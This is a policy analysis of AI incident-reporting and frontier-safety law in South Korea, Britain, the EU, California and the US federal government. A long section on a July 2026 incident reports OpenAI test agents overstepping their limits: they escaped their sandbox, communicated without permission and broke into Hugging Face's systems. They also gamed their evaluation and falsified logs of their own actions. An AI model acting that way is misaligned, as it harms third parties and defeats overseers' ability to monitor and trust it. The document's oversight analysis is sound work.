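South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) calls the country the first to establish formal safety requirements for frontier AI. The EU's duties are older, but the EU is a bloc of countries.

The safety duties in South Korea apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is essentially California's threshold. Because the total is cumulative, it probably includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

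Legal summaries differ on whether compute is the only criterion. Cooley mentions no other, but Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the draft rules as a "compute-and-risk gateway" that also covers systems otherwise designated as frontier or high-risk. If risk is an alternative to compute, the ministry can include a dangerous model below 10^26, as the European Commission can. If risk is an additional condition, a developer above 10^26 can argue that its model isn't risky enough to count.

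Article 32 of the Act gives companies with high-performance systems three duties:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT

Under South Korea's law, unlike China's rules, the government can learn of test results that reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. If a developer finds that its high-performance model gives novices substantial help with making a nerve agent, it has to assess and reduce that risk, and the ministry should learn of it from the results the developer submits. But Article 32 doesn't require outside testing, so the ministry starts with the developer's own account.

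Article 32 also requires a system for responding to incidents but sets no deadline for reporting them. The ministry sets such details in its notices, which specify what companies document, when they file and how they manage incidents. Guidelines with checklists, examples and forms rank below the notices and are not binding.

The Act applies both to companies that develop AI and to "deployers", which build products on someone else's AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A deployer can't work out how much computation went into a model it rents, so it needs the developer's figure to know whether its product contains high-performance AI.

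A different set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems for recruitment or loan screening. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both categories and have to meet both sets of requirements. A frontier model that screens job applicants would be an example.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If a company neglects its Article 32 duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027.

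*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) reports that, before the Act took effect, civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would harm South Korea's competitiveness. The civil society criticism is more convincing for the frontier duties, because few models exceed 10^26 operations and a $20,000 fine is negligible to a developer that can afford to train one. The submitted results could still be valuable if officials have the expertise to question them.

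### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is at a much earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- **Human oversight.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Disclosure.** Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
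- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Beneficial use.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on these principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The principles bind no one yet. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the Compact as a proposal that Burnham is asking other governments to support. Even if they do, each country would probably have to pass its own law before it could punish a developer for ignoring the Compact.

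The disclosure principle may be broader than China's reporting rules, because "what they know" could include dangerous abilities found in testing. But it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, the details that have caused trouble in the EU and California. The four principles also omit documentation for downstream customers.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is also offering to evaluate companies' models, but companies can decline.

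Burnham's government also plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours. The bill might cover an attack on the data centre where a model runs, but it would not cover a dangerous ability that a developer found in its own tests, because that is not an attack.

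## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026, several OpenAI models left their test environment during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, although no person had told them to. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

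The agents obtained some private data, but there were no reports of injuries. Most reporting rules are written for incidents that involve a released model, a human attacker or serious physical harm, and this incident involved none of these.

### Six weeks of disclosure

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages, both without permission |
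| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and later resumes its tests |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent running on an unknown model |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its models to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its models' role |
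| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's August report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's account changed between July and August. In its first notice, the company said its own security team had discovered the activity. In the August chronology, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and about a week after the break-in. The first notice also left out the earlier warning signs, which were the main news of the August report according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

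OpenAI first said the agents had wanted the answers to the test, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored.

An early report to a regulator would probably have contained the July version. The EU's Code of Practice requires updates, which would correct it, but California makes amendments optional, so a report there might remain uncorrected.

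### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

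Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe on the scale of a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI lost control of its models, but under SB 53 a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone.

The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, is harder to judge. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the team evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so one could argue that the exemption didn't apply.

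OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not obviously the same as defeating the company's monitoring. It could add that the deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a few altered records may not show that. Snow spoke 16 days before these findings came out, so his answer doesn't settle the question.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, but an outsider can't tell from that whether the prototype exceeded the threshold. If SB 53 had applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4.

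State senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have drawn attention to the unmonitored tests beforehand. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised a more basic problem at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the cases Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

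### Why the incident was reportable in the EU

In a legal commentary, Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in. Their commentary is not a ruling, but the Code of Practice supports their view. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25.

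The Act's own definition of a serious incident is harder to meet because it requires one of the harms it lists. The incident might qualify as serious harm to property, if the compromised servers and the cost of restoring them count. It might also qualify as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection. OpenAI said the agents took "limited private data", so the second would depend on whether the data concerned identifiable people.

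Another dispute is whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The AI Office has a stronger argument here than it would if only a prototype had escaped, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI distinguished that model from its "pre-release" one, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market.

California and the EU therefore reach different results mostly because a serious intrusion is enough under the Code, even if nobody is hurt.

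### Other US laws

Several older American laws apply to parts of an incident like this, but none was written to ensure that officials find out when a developer loses control of a model.

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. OpenAI was privately held in July 2026. If it had been public and had decided on Monday, July 20, that the incident was material, it would have had until Friday to disclose it. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information. OpenAI's agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so the rule could have applied if the company had been public. But a developer whose agents damaged only someone else's systems might have nothing to disclose.

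State data-breach laws generally require a company to notify people when an intruder obtains certain personal information about them. California requires notice within 30 days of discovery. The duty falls on the business that holds the data, which here was Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose models broke in, would have had this duty only if the agents had also taken personal information that OpenAI held. The theft of a test dataset containing no personal information wouldn't trigger these laws.

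Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The law sets no deadline for reporting an incident, but it restricts what a developer may tell customers. If a developer advertised its testing as securely contained after its staff had watched agents reach the internet, the FTC could call that deceptive. A case based on unfairness would be harder, because the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim was another company.

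The FTC can also demand evidence. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation of the OpenAI incident.

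Investigations of this kind could establish what managers knew in May, a question OpenAI excluded from the outside investigation. But they begin only after officials hear of a problem, and the agencies may never publish most of what they collect.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood studies how to control them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its offices but invited them back twice, for six days in all.

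The investigators had far more access than the public or, as far as anyone knows, any regulator. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, which is less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 records, and some records were extremely long. The team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it described as "often-unreliable". It also warned that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

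OpenAI set the terms:

- **Dates.** The investigators could examine June 26 to July 13. The first unauthorised message dates from May 12 and the alert that exposed the activity from July 19, so they had 18 of 69 days. Nearly all the records they reviewed came from the last week.
- **Subjects.** The earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's response and its planned repairs were all out of scope.
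- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the team's private report contained more than 100.
- **Money.** METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after hearing from the company.

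The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, because people outside OpenAI read the original records, corrected the explanation of the motive and published findings that were embarrassing to the company. These outside reviewers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly to the warnings, so the report is no evidence on that question.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that using the instructions and software from its commercial products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

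With hindsight from the investigation, OpenAI also improved the monitors it used to review old records. If the current system includes those improvements, its ability to catch this incident is a form of verification, because the engineers already knew what to look for. Validation would require a new test in which agents tried something the engineers had not anticipated.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight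 laced postmortem* criticized OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' verbatim reasoning and nothing about what employees had been thinking.

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions and thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

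That admission is a strong argument for making such investigations compulsory. A legal right of access would free investigators from worrying about whether the company will invite them back. METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

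### GovAI's seven recommendations

On September 18, GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on the gaps in American and European reporting rules. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had compulsory reporting. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
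2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which agent, and whose, is responsible for an action.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbors", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

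The first two would have brought the events of May and July within the rules. The fourth responds to a problem Hugging Face had when it announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them. It therefore couldn't warn the developer, whose models might have been attacking others in the meantime.

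Preserving data is especially important here because these agents had learned to falsify some of their own records, so an investigator would need a second set of logs that the agents could not reach. The third and seventh recommendations would fill gaps in the EU, where OpenAI had to report but nobody had to conduct an independent investigation or routinely pass the lessons to other developers.

Kara's third recommendation depends on how legislators define "sufficiently serious". If they set the threshold at death or injury, as California did for most incidents, they would exclude the case that prompted the brief.

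### OpenAI's request and California's response

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On August 22, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported the company's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

The request came nine days before the legislative session ended on August 31. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on outside verifiers and auditors, among the session's results. Neither law changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

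On September 18, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until November 16 to assess several possible amendments. One would make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. Others would place independent verifiers inside companies' laboratories and require a way to shut models down.

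On November 18, Governor Newsom of California published the resulting recommendations, which included wider incident reporting. On December 1, he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them. He planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" and would probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session for the bills.

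No amendment had followed by the start of December. An executive order can prepare agencies for a law but can't change SB 53's definition. If the same break-in happened again, California officials would have no more reason to demand a report than they had in July. New York and Illinois use essentially the same list of incidents, so their laws would not fill the gap in January.

### Near misses and safe harbours

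The best argument for near-miss reporting is the event of May 26, when an OpenAI agent in testing first reached the internet without permission. If developers had been required to report such events within 15 days, OpenAI's report would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in. Officials could then have asked whether the company had closed the agent's route to the internet and what else the agents had done.

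The reporting rules might not have prevented anything. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, and officials with less information might have missed it too. A reporting duty would still have given the team that noticed the activity a reason to tell the company's lawyers and senior staff.

Too many reports could cause regulators to miss the important ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A regulator could read 44 reports, but if one developer's monitors checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would produce 100 false alarms a day, more than a regulator could usefully investigate.

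The number of reports depends on what counts as one event. If each agent needed its own report, the Hugging Face incident would have produced 700 reports. A workable rule would require one report for each connected series of actions, and only after staff had confirmed it. Developers would have to report promptly when an agent reaches an outside network or enters someone else's systems. Lesser failures, such as an agent that tries to get past an access restriction, fails and stops, could go into the quarterly summaries that large developers already send California. This would also ease the sorting problem that Singer and colleagues raise.

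The more difficult objection is that companies may stop monitoring their tests. Reporting periods usually begin when a company discovers something, so a company that doesn't monitor has less to report. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the July evaluations, which would have been a legal advantage under a near-miss rule with no duty to monitor. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, but this is company policy, and another developer could choose differently.

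Even a company that monitors well may hesitate to write down what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents and now face questions from the European Commission and the FTC. Lawyers at another company could reasonably advise it to say as little as possible. The EU says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop officials from using the report to open an investigation.

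Aviation offers stronger protection. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for a near miss if the developer reported it promptly, kept the evidence and fixed the problem. The rule should not block compensation for victims or protect a company that had known about the problem for months. OpenAI could have used such a safe harbour for the escape in late May. By July 11 its agents were inside another company's systems, and the protection would no longer have applied.

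## Voluntary federal testing and the proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress has never required AI developers to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The federal government asks them to let it test their models' hacking abilities before release, under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Seven weeks later, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and outside assessments but override similar state rules.

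### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals only with the danger of cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The order has no compute threshold, so the NSA can include a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which California's law would not cover.

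A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. This release may come before the public one. If a company plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, officials could have it from August 2. An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

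All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and developers keep control of their release dates. The firm expects that parts of the framework may later appear in procurement standards and contracts, which would make them hard for government suppliers to ignore.

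The Commerce Department already had voluntary testing arrangements with several developers. Google and Microsoft had agreed to give the government access only the month before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order added classified tests by the security agencies.

It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can join. When several companies' models scan the same widely used program, its maintainers may receive many reports of the same flaw, along with some false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. Because it handles flaws that models find in other people's software, a developer whose own model has escaped would have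 no obvious reason to report the escape there.

### What is public about the framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

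Most of what outsiders know comes from a closed meeting at the White House on August 4. More than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Two people familiar with the meeting said the tests would not cover models with published weights for now. The companies came to review the framework, so attending did not commit them to submit a model.

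It is also unclear how free companies are to refuse. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that their models threaten national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for its evaluation criteria and the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

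The administration has been more open about a separate pledge. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The list of signatories doesn't show which of the six have let the government test an unreleased model.

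### What optional and secret tests can verify

Keeping a test of hacking ability secret stops developers from training a model on its questions and attackers from using its tasks as a guide. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 deemed suitable for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. Officials with full access could learn a good deal about whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

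Officials would learn much less about other dangers. The order would not cover a model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. It also doesn't require a developer to fix what officials find or to resubmit a model that changes after the test. A company could share a model on August 2, train it for three more weeks, and release a version that no official has examined.

Outsiders learn almost nothing about the testing. If a company releases a model and the government makes no announcement, officials may have tested it and found it below the threshold, or they may never have seen it. A hospital choosing a model for its software can't tell which happened, so it can't use the test as evidence of security. Researchers also can't check whether the benchmark measures what it should.

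Optional testing also lets a developer that expects a bad result opt out, unless the government pressures it to take part. Open-weight models are left out, even though testing before release matters most for them because nobody can recall them afterwards.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department legal power to demand much of this information. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft also covered matters such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925.

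U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of the risks of internal use |
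| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

The federal bill counts spending as well as sales, so it would cover some companies that California treats as small. A start-up that sells $50 million of services a year is exempt from California's stricter duties, but it would be a large frontier developer under the bill once it had spent $1 billion. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not be one, because a company has to meet both the sales and spending conditions.

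The compute threshold is a bigger weakness. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations, so the bill would not cover them. The bill lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. They are supposed to set it so that the law covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but they can't do that if training becomes more efficient and dangerous models need less compute.

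### Frameworks, regulations and penalties

A large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same subjects as California's, but federal officials would set minimum requirements. If these requirements are specific enough, they could stop a company from setting its risk thresholds so high that no model reaches them, which California's law allows.

Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they would have to send the government the unredacted version, which California does not require. But the federal ban on misleading statements would cover only what a developer knowingly puts in a transparency report, while California's covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, including one in a speech or an advertisement.

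A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations. Three sets would be due within 180 days of enactment: the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing rules for verification organisations, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates this official in one line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget beyond registration fees, which are meant to offset the cost of the registration scheme. The 180-day deadlines look optimistic if the office starts with a handful of staff.

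The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that filed an incident report ten days late could owe up to $10 million. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules would apply to frontier developers of every size, whereas California can fine only large ones. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue if the federal government had not already done so.

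In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding by the Secretary. The developer could have a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

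No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised measures like those of June 2026. The administration could still try to justify an export restriction on other grounds.

### Which incidents developers would report

The bill copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the condition that caused most of the problems, so theft of model weights and loss of control would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

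If the FRONTIER Act had been law in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, provided its prototype exceeded 10^26 operations. The company linked its models to the break-in on July 20, so the report would have been due on July 23, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". When an OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission in late May, the company could have argued that it never lost control because its staff could still shut the agent down. A company that doesn't monitor its tests also might never learn enough to start the 72-hour period.

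### How independent verification organisations would work

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to verify whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Despite the name, an IVO's work is closer to validation, since it could conclude that a company had fully followed its framework and was still dangerous.

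An applicant for a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and metrics, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for making companies correct problems, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on this.

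The developer would "retain" an IVO, meaning it would choose one of the licensed organisations and presumably pay it. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bans fees that depend on the findings and forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs doesn't repeat these bans, so they would apply to IVOs only if the Under Secretary included them in the conflict-of-interest regulations.

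**Access.** The IVO could request unredacted documents, records, systems and interviews with staff, including for models that the developer used only internally. The developer could impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no comparable rights, and OpenAI chose the dates and subjects they could examine.

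The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the company simultaneously. If a report arrived on March 1, the rest of the month would look like this:

1. By March 15, the company tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. By March 31, the company sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

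The IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

It would apply an unusual standard, under which a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, if a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $500 million. A developer that plausibly predicted $10 billion in benefits would pass, even if cheap safeguards could have removed most of the risk. None of the benefits would have to go to the people who bear the risk.

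In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the company that wants to release a risky model would still do the initial cost-benefit analysis. An IVO would review that analysis, but the developer would presumably supply the forecast of benefits.

### When a company picks its own examiner

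A developer choosing an IVO could read the summaries of other companies' reports and hire the IVO that seemed most lenient. IVOs would also have few possible clients. If there were six very large developers and three IVOs with two clients each, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its assessment income. It would therefore depend financially on AI companies despite being formally independent of the industry.

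Evaluators can feel pressure even when the company isn't paying them. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident but still worried that harsh findings might discourage future invitations. The bill doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the company before submitting it to the government.

The main check on leniency is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. This gives an IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds. But catastrophes are rare, so leniency would usually go unnoticed, whereas a client annoyed by a strict report could leave soon after receiving it. If a lenient IVO overlooked a flaw with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, the chance of the disaster exposing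 it within five years would be about 5% (1 − 0.99^5).

Repeat assessments are more promising. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the bill's wording would allow a different IVO to do it. The bill permits but doesn't require officials to regularly repeat a random sample of assessments. If they did, a lenient IVO would face a realistic risk of discovery.

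An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from its wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and following the regulations would be a complete defence. There is a reasonable argument for some immunity, because few organisations could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim. But the bill also sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, so losing its licence is almost the only penalty it would face.

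Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praised the idea of competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). The immunity clause seems to undercut that accountability.

The company wouldn't have to follow the IVO's advice. It would have to describe what it intends to do and publish the results, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. For example, if an IVO advised keeping a model off the company's internal network until someone repairs the monitoring, and the company replied that it disagreed, the IVO would call the response inadequate and officials would know about it. They could then use an emergency order only if they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe.

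It is also unclear whether IVOs could do the work. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar federal proposal by OpenAI for relying on audits and risk evaluations whose methods do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can approve an applicant's plan only by finding it adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. If no applicant could meet that standard without such methods, there would be no IVOs, and the duty to hire one, which starts a year after the first licence, would never begin.

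### Which state laws the bill would displace

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children, and set conditions for their own purchases.

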